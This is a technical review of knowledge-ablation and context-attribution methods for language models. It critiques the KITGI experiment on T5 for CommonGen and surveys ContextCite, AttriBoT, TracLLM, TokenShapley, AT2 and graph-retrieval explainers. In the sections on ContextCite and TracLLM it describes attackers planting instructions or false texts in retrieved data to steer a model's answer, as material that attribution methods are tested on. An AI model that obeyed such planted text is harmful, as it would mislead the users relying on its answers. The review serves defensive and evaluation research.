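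Many of the faulty sentences they print also use a concept twice. The model generated "A car is driving on a car" for car, drive and phone, and "A dog is racing against a dog in a race" for dog, pull and race. The knife sentence repeats "throw". Zhao, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Generative Commonsense Reasoning*, found the same fault in BART without any supplied knowledge. BART repeated at least one concept in 34.2% of its CommonGen test sentences.

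They reduced this to 3.2% by changing the order of the input words. One BART model drafts a sentence, and a program lists the concepts in the order the draft uses them. A second BART model, trained on inputs in the same order as their target sentences, writes the final sentence from that list. This raised BLEU-4 from 26.3 to 34.1, above KG-BART's 30.9. Even the ordinary BART model reached 33.0 when they tried every order of the concepts and kept the most probable sentence. In their 2023 study of concept order, Zhang and colleagues also found that better ordering improved all five models they tested.

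Models of this kind are therefore very sensitive to how their input is arranged. Deleting relations in KITGI also moved the concepts closer together, which could have caused some of the repetition.

### What selection does to plausibility

The way the researchers chose the 121 items guarantees a plausibility score of 100% in the full condition and 0% in the no-knowledge condition, regardless of how much the relations helped. Because the score starts at 100%, no item could improve after filtering.

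This makes the usual significance test uninformative. Researchers normally compare yes-or-no scores on the same items with McNemar's test, which ignores items whose score stayed the same and counts the changes in each direction. The test assumes that gains and losses are equally likely if the removal has no effect. In KITGI, 79 items got worse and none got better. Under that assumption, the chance of all 79 changes going the same way is about 1 in 3 × 10²³, which looks like overwhelming evidence of an effect.

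But the test assumes that changes in both directions were possible. If someone added a comma to every KITGI input and six of the 121 sentences became implausible, six losses and no gains would give a p-value of 0.03, which most journals would accept as significant. The same comma might have improved six sentences among the 872 excluded items, but the experiment would have missed them. Any change to the input that made a few of the 121 sentences implausible would produce a significant result.

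The no-knowledge condition has the opposite problem. None of the 121 sentences was plausible without relations, but 42, about a third, were plausible with the 976 relations that the researchers had judged less useful. Some of these relations may have helped, but regression to the mean probably explains part of the rise from 0 to 42 and part of the fall from 121 to 42.

The companion study gives a rough idea of how many of the losses regression to the mean could explain. In it, adding relations corrected 116 of the 217 sentences that were faulty without them. At one extreme, the relations corrected those 116 reliably, and generating again from the full input would lose almost none of them. At the other extreme, the relations gave every faulty item a 53% chance of a good sentence on each attempt. About 56 of KITGI's 121 sentences would then fail on a second attempt with nothing removed, and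 regression to the mean could explain most of the 79 losses.

Martínez-Murillo and colleagues don't give their decoding settings. Lin and colleagues used beam search for T5, keeping the five most probable partial sentences at each step. Beam search normally gives the same output for the same input, so the output would look stable in a second run on the full input, even if any small change to that input would spoil the sentence.

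If the relations the researchers selected were responsible for the improvement, deleting them should undo it. This happened in 79 of 121 cases. But the result can't show that relevant knowledge is critical for commonsense generation in general, because the researchers didn't filter the relations for the other 872 items.

### Coverage is better evidence

The fall in coverage is much harder to attribute to selection, because the researchers chose the items for plausibility. Ten of the sentences they accepted in the full condition had a concept missing, so coverage could improve after filtering as well as get worse.

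The tables don't show how many of those ten became complete. If none did, 78 items lost a concept and none recovered one. If all ten did, 88 lost one and ten recovered one. Either result would be very unlikely by chance. Selecting for plausibility may even have lowered coverage slightly in the full condition. Coverage is also less open to biased rating, because it depends only on whether the word is in the sentence.

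The best defence of the experiment is that something about the filtered condition made T5-Large leave out required words in 73% of the sentences, up from 8%.

But T5-Large doesn't normally need supplied relations to include the required words. When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned it on CommonGen without any relations, it included 97.04% of the required concepts on the same 993 development items. Each item has at most five concepts, so a sentence that leaves any out is missing at least a fifth of them. So at most 14.8% of the sentences, or 147, could have been missing a concept.

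The no-knowledge condition would be as bad as the filtered one on KITGI's 121 selected items only if 88 of those 147 or fewer incomplete sentences fell among them. That is possible, because the model did badly on these items without relations. But the researchers labelled them for plausibility, and the only example they print of a failed no-knowledge sentence that belongs in KITGI, "A man riding a bike to the music", contains every concept. They don't report coverage for the no-knowledge sentences, though it would be easy to add and one of the most useful numbers to have.

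If coverage was high with no relations and very low with 60% of them, the loss of useful facts can't fully explain the low coverage. Either the remaining relations lowered it, or the model had learned to rely on a full list, or the filtered sentences came from a different model.

### Wrong meanings left in the input

The remaining relations could easily have made the output worse, because the researchers deliberately kept the ones that didn't fit the scene. For "watch", four of the five relations in the full input concerned timepieces, and after filtering, all of them did. The model lost a helpful relation and was left with only misleading ones for that word.

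The KITGI paper begins with the hypothesis that unrelated or wrong knowledge critically affects a generator's output. The filtered condition tests this fairly well, since it supplies the relations left after a person has removed the most relevant ones. But the paper concludes that relevant knowledge is critical, which is a different claim. A model that writes well with no relations and badly with misleading ones would support the hypothesis, but it wouldn't need relevant knowledge unless it was also given misleading relations.

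In both cases, a system that looks up "watch" in ConceptNet should choose relations for the right meaning. But if misleading relations caused the damage, supplying none might work nearly as well.

KITGI lacks a random-removal control, which would help. Deleting four of the fifteen relations for look, watch and window at random would leave the link between "watch" and "look" in place about 73% of the time. Over the whole dataset, deleting 659 relations at random would remove only about 266 of the 659 that the researchers considered relevant. If coverage still fell to around 33 sentences, the drop would have little to do with the relevance of the deleted relations. The control isn't difficult to run, as Li and colleagues included random selection among their ways of choosing ConceptNet relations for CommonGen.

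### Was it the same model?

Martínez-Murillo and colleagues list retraining in the outline of their method but don't mention it in the detailed account. Retraining on filtered knowledge would need filtered training inputs. CommonGen has 32,651 training concept sets, but the researchers filtered the relations by hand for only 121 development items. They could have retrained on those 121 items, which would be far too few, or on the unfiltered training inputs, which would have no clear purpose. Most likely, "retrained" is a loose description and the weights stayed the same.

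If the weights did change, the experiment is no longer an input ablation, and a badly trained second model could by itself explain the loss of coverage. Running the full inputs through whichever model generated the filtered sentences would show whether it does. If about 111 of the 121 sentences came out complete, the weights would not explain the loss.

### The ratings

As in the companion study, the researchers don't report the number of raters, their agreement or whether they knew which condition each sentence came from. The plausibility labels in the two tables also come from different rounds of rating. The full sentences kept their labels from when the researchers selected the items, and only the filtered sentences got new ones. If the raters became stricter between rounds, the plausibility ratings would have fallen even for equally good sentences.

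Some of the published labels are debatable. "A man riding a bike to the music" is labelled implausible, although many people would accept it, and the item is in KITGI only because of that label. For another item, with the concepts cat, clip and hold, T5-Large generated "A cat is holding a clip" when given all the relations. The researchers labelled that sentence implausible, so the item shouldn't be among the 121, but its filtered sentence, "A cat holding a clipped cat", still appears among their rated examples.

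Related work by the same group suggests how much raters can differ. In *Do LLMs exhibit the same commonsense capabilities across languages?* (Martínez-Murillo, Lloret and colleagues, 2025), three people rated 20 English sentences from a small Llama model for commonsense on a five-point scale. At least two raters gave the same score for 15 sentences (75%), and all three gave different scores for the other five. Three people choosing scores at random would reach 52% on this measure, so 75% shows less agreement than it seems to. Yes-or-no ratings should be easier to agree on, but one person's labels for borderline sentences are still uncertain.

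Disagreement of this kind probably can't explain most of the 79 losses, since it is hard to imagine anyone accepting "A car is driving on a car". Such disagreement could change the count by perhaps ten or twenty, and it affects both the selection of items and the final score.

### Checks that need only the released data

Martínez-Murillo and colleagues have put KITGI on GitHub. They say each of the 121 entries contains the concepts, both sentences with their labels, and the relations before and after filtering. Readers can therefore make several checks without running a model.

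A program could count the missing concepts in both sets of sentences. New raters could judge all 242 sentences in random order without knowing the condition, which would measure agreement and remove any difference between rating rounds. Someone could also mark the relations that use the wrong sense of a word, and test whether the model left out those words more often than others. If most of the missing words resemble "watch" and "fall", misleading relations probably caused much of the damage. This would be weaker evidence than an experiment, since ambiguous words may be harder to use even without misleading relations.

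No published follow-up seems to have carried out these checks or rerun the experiment. The KITGI paper lists other languages as future work, and the study with the five-point scale covers English, Spanish, Dutch and Valencian. But that study compares outputs with and without whole sentences of context, with mixed results, and doesn't remove selected parts of the context.

### A better experiment

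One rerun could address all of these doubts. For each one, the table lists a change to the experiment and the result that would support the original conclusion.

| Doubt | Change | Result that would support the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The items were selected for success | Draw items at random before generating anything | Removal lowers the average score, counting gains and losses |
| Good sentences were lucky or fragile | Generate the full condition again, and once more with the relations shuffled | Most sentences stay plausible and complete |
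| Any deletion might do the same damage | Delete equally many relations at random, over several draws | Random deletion does much less damage |
| Misleading relations did the damage | Delete wrong-meaning relations too | The score stays low without them |
| The weights may have changed | Use one saved model for every condition | The fall is about as large |
| The researchers chose the relations by eye | Fix a rule for relevance in advance | The fall is about as large |
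| The raters may have been biased | Hide the conditions and use at least two raters | The fall is about as large |

The test for misleading relations needs four versions of each input. For "watch", they would leave these relations:

| Version | Relations left for "watch" |
|---|---|
| Full | time, wrist, clock, look |
| Relevant relations removed | time, wrist, clock |
| Wrong-meaning relations removed | look |
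| Both removed | none |

If the model leaves out "watch" whenever the link to "look" is missing, it needed that link. If it uses "watch" again once the timepiece relations are gone too, they were the problem. Over many items, the researcher can divide the total effect in the same way:

full − relevant removed = (full − both removed) + (both removed − relevant removed).

Suppose 80% of sentences are plausible and complete with the full input, 40% with only the relevant relations removed, and 65% with the misleading relations removed as well. Removing only the relevant relations then lowers the score by 40 points, but 25 of those points come from misleading relations with nothing to correct them. The other 15 remain when the misleading relations are also removed. Having the same saved model generate sentences with no knowledge in the input would show whether those 15 points depend on having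 some relations there.

A program could find many of the misleading relations. Lin and colleagues showed their annotators whether each concept was a noun or a verb, and Li and colleagues used these labels to extract only relations that matched. For "watch", "fall" and probably "stick", the relations describe a noun where the sentence needs a verb, so this filter should remove them. It would miss relations that describe the wrong meaning of a word when both meanings are nouns.

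Relevance is harder to define by rule. CommonGen's development set has about four human-written sentences for each concept set, and a relation could count as relevant if the word or phrase it leads to appears in any of them. This rule is crude and would miss some useful relations, but nobody could adjust it after seeing the model's output. Alternatively, two people could mark the relevant relations by hand in advance.

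The dataset from the multilingual study by Martínez-Murillo and colleagues includes fluent sentences that contain all the required words but make no sense. A language model generated these sentences, and the researchers checked them by hand. Mixing some of them with ordinary human-written sentences in the rating task would show how often each rater accepts nonsensical sentences or rejects sensible ones.

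The experiment wouldn't have to be very large. If a removal changes the score of about 10% of items, the standard error of the average effect is roughly √(0.10 / *n*), where *n* is the number of items. With 300 items, the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points, small enough to detect an effect of 5 or 6 points. The four versions above, plus the shuffled, random-removal and no-knowledge conditions, would produce 2,100 sentences with one random draw per item. Each rater would need about six hours at ten seconds a sentence.

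## Dividing the effect among individual knowledge elements

KITGI measures one combined effect for all the relations missing from an input. To find out which missing relation changed a particular sentence, a researcher has to remove relations one at a time and in combination, because the effect of removing one can depend on which others remain.

### Two relations, three cases

Suppose an item has only two relations, A and B, and the output is either right (1) or wrong (0). The researcher can run the model on four inputs. The table shows three possible patterns of results.

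| Case | No relations | A only | B only | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The model needs both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A corrects B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of the first two cases. In one, a user asks when the second season of *Andor* comes out. One text in the input states the date, and another, planted by an attacker, contains an instruction to output the same date. Either text alone produces the answer. In the other, the question is whether Alice or Charlie is taller. One text states that Alice is taller than Bob and the other that Bob is taller than Charlie, so the model needs both.

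KITGI describes a possible example of the third case, in which the link between "watch" and "look" may have helped only by counteracting the relations about clocks.

Let *v* be the score of the output for a given input. Three numbers can summarise each case:

- The leave-one-out score of A is *v*(A, B) − *v*(B), the loss when only A is removed.
- The Shapley value of A is the average of what A adds when it comes first, *v*(A) − *v*(none), and what it adds when it comes second, *v*(A, B) − *v*(B).
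- The interaction is *v*(A, B) − *v*(A) − *v*(B) + *v*(none), the amount by which the presence of one relation changes the effect of the other.

| Case | Leave-one-out (A, B) | Shapley (A, B) | Interaction | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | −1 | 1 |
| The model needs both | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| A corrects B | 1, 0 | 0.5, −0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Leave-one-out scores miss redundancy. In the first case, each relation scores zero, even though removing both makes the output wrong. In the second, the scores add up to twice the total effect. In the third, A looks valuable and B looks harmless, but the model would do just as well without either.

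Shapley values always add up to the total effect, and in the third case they correctly show that B is harmful. But they are identical in the first two cases, even though deleting one relation does nothing in the first and ruins the output in the second. In the third case, A's score of 0.5 also doesn't show that A helps only when B is present.

The interaction separates the first case from the second, but the researcher also needs the total effect to separate the second from the third. With only two relations, reporting all four outcomes is simplest.

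### Necessary and sufficient sets

A set of relations *S* is **sufficient** for an output if the model produces that output from *S* alone (*v*(*S*) = 1). It is **necessary** if the model stops producing the output when we remove all of *S* from the full set of supplied relations *K* (*v*(*K* without *S*) = 0).

When either relation is enough, each is sufficient and neither is necessary by itself, but the pair is necessary. When the model needs both, each is necessary and only the pair is sufficient. When A corrects B, A is necessary if B is present, but the empty set is sufficient. A relation can therefore be necessary in a particular input without being necessary for the task.

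Adding misleading information to a sufficient set can also stop it from working. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem with two stricter definitions from game theory. In a unanimity game, the model gives the output exactly when the input contains every member of some set, whatever else it contains. In an existence game, the model gives the output exactly when the input contains at least one member of the set. The first two cases fit these definitions, but the third fits neither, because the output is right even with no relations.

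### The cost of scoring 13 or 14 relations

With *n* relations, the Shapley value of relation *i* is its average contribution over all the orders in which the relations could be added:

φ*ᵢ* = Σ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum runs over every set *S* that doesn't contain *i*, and |*S*| is the number of relations in it. Fourteen relations have about 87 billion orders, but many orders pass through the same sets, so one run for each of the 2¹⁴ = 16,384 sets is enough. Thirteen relations need 8,192 runs.

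The table gives the work needed to score one item with 14 relations, roughly the KITGI average, assuming greedy decoding and a rater who takes ten seconds per sentence.

| Calculation | Runs | Rating time |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 15 | 2.5 minutes |
| Leave-one-out, plus every pair removed together | 106 | 18 minutes |
| Shapley values from 100 random orders | 1,302 | 3.6 hours |
| Exact Shapley values | 16,384 | 45 hours |

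The sampling method starts with no relations, adds them one at a time in a random order and records how much each one changes the score. Each order takes 13 new runs, since all orders share the empty and full inputs. Each change lies between −1 and 1, so after 100 orders the standard error of a relation's value is at most 0.1. That is accurate enough to find a relation that nearly always matters, but not to rank several minor ones.

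The exact calculation quickly becomes impossible for larger items. An item with five concepts and five relations for each would need 33.5 million runs.

For KITGI, removing relations in pairs would probably reveal the most for the effort involved. It would detect when two relations can replace each other, as "see" and "seeing" might, but not when three can. A researcher could also treat all the relations for one concept as a single element. An item with three concepts would then have only eight possible inputs, so the researcher could test every combination and split up only the groups that affect the output.

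Rating would often take much less time than the table suggests, because many inputs will produce the same sentence. Human ratings are still the main obstacle, and most methods for scoring individual elements avoid these ratings by measuring the model's probabilities.

### ContextCite: predicting the effect of any removal

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*, fit a simple surrogate model that predicts how the probability of a response changes when different parts of the input are missing. They call these parts sources, and usually each source is a sentence. The method extends LIME, which does the same for classifiers, and has five steps:

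1. Generate a response *R* from the full input and keep it fixed.
2. Choose a random subset of the sources, keeping each one with probability one half.
3. Delete the other sources and compute the probability *p* that the model would now generate *R*, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens.
4. Repeat for many subsets, and convert each probability to its logit, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, but logits can take any value, which suits a linear model better.
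5. Fit a linear model that predicts the logit from which sources were present. The weight of each source is its score.

They fit the weights using LASSO, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. This works well if only a few sources affect the response, which they found was usually true for summaries and answers to questions. In theory, the number of runs needed then grows in proportion to *k* log *d*, where *d* is the number of sources and *k* is the number that affect the response.

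In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 32 runs, a third of what leave-one-out would need. Two sentences were mainly responsible for the answer, and removing both changed the logit by about the sum of their separate effects.

ContextCite doesn't always need fewer runs than leave-one-out. News articles in the ContextCite tests averaged 32 sentences, so leave-one-out needed about as many runs as 32 random removals. For an item with 14 relations, leave-one-out needs fewer runs.

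The score for a single sentence of the response is its probability given the sentences before it. This can hide a source's influence. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old," the second sentence follows from the first, which stays in place during scoring. Removing the birth date from the input may therefore not change the second sentence's score, even though the age depends on that date.

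### Two ways to evaluate the scores

Let *p*(*R* | *S*) be the probability of the original response when the input contains only the sources in *S*. Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluate a scoring method in two ways. The first removes the *k* sources with the highest scores:

top-*k* drop = log *p*(*R* | all sources) − log *p*(*R* | all except the top *k*).

A larger drop means the method found more influential sources. With natural logarithms, a drop of 2.3 means the response is ten times less likely.

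The second measure, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), tests whether the scores predict the effects of random removals. For random subsets *S*₁, …, *Sₘ*, it is

LDS = rank correlation between *p*(*R* | *Sⱼ*) and the sum of the scores of the sources in *Sⱼ*.

An LDS of 1 means that the scores put all the tested subsets in the right order.

The ContextCite paper compared its method with leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and the similarity of each source to the response. The responses came from Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two for question answering and one for news summaries. With only 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat the other methods on both measures. Attention weights did nearly as well with Llama but badly with Phi-3.

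ContextCite's success is partly due to the choice of test, because it fits the probability of the original response, and methods that predict that probability well score better on both measures. The choice of test also affects the comparison with Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by giving different subsets different weights in the linear fit. ContextCite weights them equally and found sources with larger top-*k* drops, especially from few runs. But Shapley values divide credit for the whole effect, so the sources with the highest values aren't necessarily the set whose removal lowers the probability most.

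A linear surrogate also fits interactions poorly. In the three cases above, fitting an ordinary linear model to the four right-or-wrong scores gives exactly the Shapley values as weights, but every prediction is off by 0.25. The LDS, a rank correlation, is still 0.82 in each case. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest holding out a few removals from the fit and using them to check whether to trust the attribution scores. This check is sensible, but the size of the errors matters as well as the rank correlation.

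They expect the method to have difficulty when many sources contain the same information. Suppose five relations are interchangeable and the model needs only one of them. A random removal deletes all five once in 32 runs on average, so there is a 36% chance that none of 32 runs will delete them all. The surrogate would then show no effect from any of them.

### Probability of one response, quality of another

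ContextCite scores a response that the model has already written, whereas an ablation like KITGI's tests whether the model writes a worse response once the knowledge is removed.

For example, the link between "room" and "living" probably changed T5-Large's "a room" to "a living room", but the sentence was plausible either way. Removing the link would probably make the "living room" sentence much less likely, so the link would get a high score even though it didn't improve commonsense accuracy. A misleading relation could also get a high positive score for producing a bad sentence.

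Measuring the probability of a fixed response requires no rater and can reveal small effects. A researcher could use it to find candidate relations, then delete those relations, generate new sentences and have people rate those sentences. The ratings would connect the scores to commonsense accuracy.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues did regenerate responses in one application. They had Llama-3-8B answer a question from the full text, used ContextCite to score each sentence's effect on the answer, and asked the model again with only the top-scoring sentences as context. This improved average answer quality on 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, and Natural Questions, which uses whole Wikipedia articles.

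The improvement is a little surprising, since the sentences were chosen for their influence on the original answer, which could be wrong. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes found the right sentences but misinterpreted them because of the irrelevant text around them. Pruning helps in those cases, but not when the model relied on the wrong sentences.

They also used the scores to check answers. They gave the model the top-scoring sources, those that had most influenced its answer, and asked whether these sources supported the answer. The probability the model assigned to "yes" separated right answers from wrong ones better than when it checked against the full text.

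A third application was finding instructions that an attacker had hidden in the input. ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time. In one exception, the model had refused to summarise an article about Tupper Lake, New York, and ContextCite instead picked out a sentence about a man who set himself on fire in protest. The model refused to discuss that sentence even without the planted text, so the method had probably found a real cause of the refusal.

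### AttriBoT: faster leave-one-out scores

Leave-one-out needs one run for every source, plus one for the full input, which takes a lot of computation for long texts and large models. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) combines several ways to reduce it.

- **Reusing calculations.** Most current language models process text from left to right, so removing a sentence doesn't affect the calculations for anything before it. Reusing them saves about half the work in theory and made the method 1.6 times as fast in practice.
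- **Scoring groups first.** The program removes whole paragraphs, keeps those with the largest effects and then scores only their sentences.
- **Using a smaller model.** A small model computes how likely the large model's response is with each source missing. For a response from Llama with 70 billion parameters, the scores from an 8-billion-parameter version had a correlation of 0.94 with the large model's own, and those from a 1-billion-parameter version 0.88.

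The small model can also select the promising sources first, so that the large model scores only those. Together, these techniques can make scoring more than 300 times as fast, and about 30 times as fast as generating the response.

Most of this would be of little use for KITGI. T5 reads its input in both directions at once, so changing one relation affects the calculations for all the others, and none can be reused. KITGI's inputs are also short, and the savings matter most for a large model with hundreds of retrieved passages.

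AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out scores, so it also gives interchangeable facts a score near zero. Scoring whole paragraphs first could reveal these facts if both copies are in the same paragraph, because they would be removed together. But the next step removes sentences one at a time, so the remaining copy would again make up for the missing one. On HotpotQA, Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between a paragraph's score and the sum of its sentences' scores, which suggests that such duplicates are uncommon there. ConceptNet relations for one word are probably more repetitive.

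### TracLLM: finding several texts with the same effect

Redundancy is common when someone plants false information. An attacker may add several copies of a claim to a database so that a search program is likely to retrieve at least one. TracLLM, the system by Wang and colleagues, searches a long input for the *K* texts that contributed most to an output.

The method first divides the input into at most 2*K* groups and estimates a Shapley value for each. It keeps the best *K* groups, splits each in half and scores the halves, repeating this until each group holds a single text. The number of model runs grows logarithmically with the number of texts, whereas in ordinary Shapley sampling it grows linearly.

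In one set of tests, Wang and colleagues added five malicious texts to a database for each question. After Llama-3.1-8B received 50 retrieved texts and gave the attacker's false answer, each method had to identify the malicious texts. The table shows the share of selected texts that were malicious on three question-answering datasets, and the time per question on the first, Natural Questions (NQ).

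| Method | NQ | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO | Seconds (NQ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 32.5 |
| Asking the model to cite its sources | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.9 |
| Shapley values from 10 random orders | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 152.2 |
| ContextCite with 500 runs | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 179.5 |
| Supplying each text alone | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 1.8 |
| TracLLM | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 144.2 |

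Leave-one-out does badly, as the first two-relation case would predict. When any of five texts can produce the false answer, removing one changes little.

The simplest alternative, supplying each text alone and measuring the probability of the false answer, works surprisingly well. It comes within three points of TracLLM on all three datasets and is 80 times as fast on NQ. It works because nearly every malicious text is enough by itself to produce the false answer. It would fail on the question about Alice and Charlie, where neither fact is enough alone, so TracLLM's extra computation is easier to justify when the answer depends on combining texts.

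Wang and colleagues also prove that TracLLM with Shapley values finds all the responsible texts if the output is a unanimity or existence game and *K* is at least the number of responsible texts. The proof doesn't cover texts that cancel each other out.

Two of their refinements make the scores less suitable for measuring the size of an effect. They average only a group's largest contributions, for example the top 20%, instead of its contributions over all the sampled orders. They also take the highest score when they combine several scoring methods. This helps find texts that matter only in certain combinations. But if we kept only the larger contribution of each relation in the two-relation cases, both relations would score 1 in the first and second cases, and the misleading relation in the third would score 0 instead of −0.5. The scores would no longer add up to the total effect or show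 that a relation did harm.

### Scores without new removals

Two other methods score a new response without running the model on reduced versions of its input.

*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) computes exact Shapley values, but for a much simpler predictor than the language model. The program stores each token in the supplied text with a numerical representation of the words before it. For each token in the response, it finds the stored tokens whose preceding words are most similar to those before the response token. A vote among these neighbours predicts the next token, and a stored token receives credit if adding it makes the vote produce the correct token. This predictor is simple enough that the values can be calculated without trying every subset.

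On Verifiability-Granular, a set of 197 examples in which people marked the passage that supported particular words, TokenShapley identified the right passage 82% to 85% of the time, depending on the model. That was 11 to 23 percentage points better than a method that compares the model's internal representations. On a test of finding values in a long random list, both TokenShapley and ContextCite with 64 runs scored 100%.

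These results show that the method can locate where an answer appears in a text, but not that the language model used that passage. For news summaries, Xiao and colleagues removed the top-scoring sentences and measured the fall in log-probability. ContextCite with 64 runs did better than TokenShapley, with drops of 1.38 against 1.01 for Llama-3 and 1.48 against 1.33 for Mistral.

The method also gives positive credit only to tokens that match a token in the response, such as a date that the model copied from a passage. It therefore couldn't credit "two wheels" for leading a model to write "riding", which is the kind of influence that matters in commonsense generation.

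Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, train a program to predict the effects of removal. Their method, AT2, uses the language model's attention weights, which control how much each token draws on earlier ones. A model has many attention heads, each with its own set of weights, and some are much better guides to influence than others. AT2 learns a coefficient for each head, and the score of source *i* is

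score*ᵢ* = Σ θ*ₕ* × *aₕ*(*i*),

where *aₕ*(*i*) is the attention that head *h* gives to the source while the model writes the response, and θ*ₕ* is the coefficient for that head.

Learning the coefficients took about 64,000 runs, because each of 2,000 examples was run 32 times with random parts of its input removed. Scoring a new response then takes less than half the time of one run. The scores were about as accurate as those from fitting a separate surrogate with many removals for each response. With Phi-3.5-mini, they were much more accurate than a plain average of the attention weights. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked nearly as well as those learned from the task itself.

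A surrogate with 32 runs per response takes fewer runs than training AT2 until there are about 2,000 responses to score. KITGI has 121 items, so surrogates for all of them would take only 3,872 runs. AT2 makes more sense for a service that answers thousands of questions a day with the same model.

On HotpotQA, pruning the input with AT2 improved answers more than pruning with a 32-run surrogate, which is good evidence that AT2's scores are useful. But for any particular response the scores are still predictions, so a researcher who wants to claim that a fact changed that response should remove the fact and check whether the response changes.

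### Removing nodes and links in graph-based retrieval

Some question-answering systems retrieve part of a knowledge graph, turn it into text and add it to the prompt. Since 2025, researchers have developed several methods for explaining such systems by changing the retrieved graph. These methods are the most similar to KITGI, though they explain answers to questions, while KITGI explains descriptions of everyday scenes.

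KG-SMILE, by Zehtabi Sabeti Moghaddam (2025), works much like ContextCite. It changes the graph in controlled ways, measures how similar the resulting outputs are, and fits a weighted linear surrogate to identify the most influential entities and relations. The evaluation measures include how well the surrogate matches the system and how stable its explanations are.

*KGRAG-Ex* (Balanos, Chasanis and colleagues, 2025) uses direct removal. A language model extracted a medical graph of about 53,000 nodes and 133,000 links from reference articles. For each multiple-choice question, the system finds the shortest path in the graph between the entities in the question and gives the path to the model as text. The researchers then remove one node, link or whole triple at a time and check whether the model's answer changes.

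In their main example, Balanos and colleagues asked the model what to call a condition in which a baby's lack of kidneys leads to too little amniotic fluid (oligohydramnios) and so to underdeveloped lungs (pulmonary hypoplasia). The path linked pulmonary hypoplasia to oligohydramnios through a third condition, persistent pulmonary hypertension in the newborn. The model answered "an association" when given the full path, and "a sequence" when they removed the third condition.

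The explanation for the user then names that condition as the most important one for answering the question. But doctors call this chain of events the Potter sequence, so the model was wrong with the full path and right after the removal, which means the condition made the answer worse. A method that records only whether the answer changed can't distinguish helpful elements from harmful ones.

The same example also suggests a problem with removing parts of a triple. Removing the node left two unfinished fragments, one of which was "pulmonary hypoplasia IS RISK FACTOR FOR". Removing only the label of the second link also left a gap and changed the answer. Removing the whole second triple, which left the first one intact, did not change the answer. The broken format, rather than the missing fact, may therefore have changed the answer. Removing whole triples, as in KITGI, avoids this problem.

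Removing a triple had the strongest influence overall. On the medical exam dataset MedMCQA, it accounted for 57 of 128 cases, compared with 41 for nodes and 30 for links. On MMLU, a broader set of exam questions, it accounted for 23 of 37. These figures show how the cases were split among the three kinds of removal, not how often a removal changed the answer.

Balanos and colleagues also found that the most influential nodes tended to have either the most or the fewest links of any node on the path. That may be partly because the paths are short. On a path of three nodes, two will usually have either the most or the fewest links, so we would need to compare the influential nodes with randomly chosen ones.

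The method's clearest advantage is that it needed about 20 model calls per question, compared with 61 to 65 for RAG-Ex, an earlier method that removes a few words at a time from retrieved text.

Li, Bladinieres and colleagues (2026), in *XGRAG*, remove nodes and links from graphs built from stories. After each removal, they generate a new answer and define the importance of the missing element as

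importance = 1 − similarity between the original and new answers.

All the scores for a question are then divided by the highest one. The top element always gets a score of 1, even if removing it hardly changed the answer, so the scores can't show that the graph as a whole had little effect.

XGRAG first merges duplicate nodes, such as "Gold Watch", "Watch" and "The Watch". Without this step, removing one node leaves the same information in the others. In a test on *Goldilocks and the Three Bears*, merging raised the F1 score from 0.41 to 0.71. We would expect this increase if duplicates made each other's effects harder to measure, but the test covers only one story, and merging also changes the list of elements that the method has to classify. A similar step could combine "see" and "seeing" in KITGI.

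Across all the stories, removing nodes gave an F1 score of 0.62, against 0.54 for removing words with RAG-Ex. Removing links scored 0.52, against 0.34 for removing sentences.

These scores depend on an unusual definition of importance. XGRAG's evaluation counts a node or link as important if its text is similar to the model's original answer, so the node "Clothes" qualifies for the answer "They set off to wash clothes". A method that only measured this similarity would get a perfect score without removing anything. Methods would also lose points for correctly identifying an influential fact worded differently from the answer. The results therefore show that XGRAG's scores match text similarity more closely than RAG-Ex's do, but not that they are better at identifying what caused the answer.

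Li and colleagues acknowledge that this measure may introduce bias and propose using human annotations in future. Human judgements of relevance would be an improvement, but people can't see which facts a model used either. A more direct test would apply the top-*k* drop to the graph, removing the highest-scoring nodes together and comparing the damage with that from removing the same number of random nodes.

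## When the model already knows what was removed

If a language model learned a fact in training, the fact remains in its weights after being removed from the input. For example, removing the fact that a bike has two wheels may leave the output unchanged, even if the output depends on that fact.

### Four cases

A fact can be in the input or not, and in the weights or not.

| | In the weights | Not in the weights |
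|---|---|---|
| In the input | The model can use either copy | The model can use only the input |
| Not in the input | The model can use only the weights | The model has to guess or do without |

Removing a fact from the input should hurt performance on a task that depends on it when the model doesn't already know the fact, but should have little or no effect when it does. If the task doesn't depend on the fact, removing it should make no difference in either case. An effect of zero can therefore mean that the fact was irrelevant or that the model already knew it.

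### Did the text matter, or the knowledge?

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, distinguish whether the text of an input passage contributed to the response from whether the knowledge in it did. In their example, a programmer asks about the command df.append() in version 1 of pandas, a Python library for handling data, and a passage correctly states that the command works. If the model already learned this in training, removing the passage leaves the answer unchanged, so a method based on removal gives the passage a low score.

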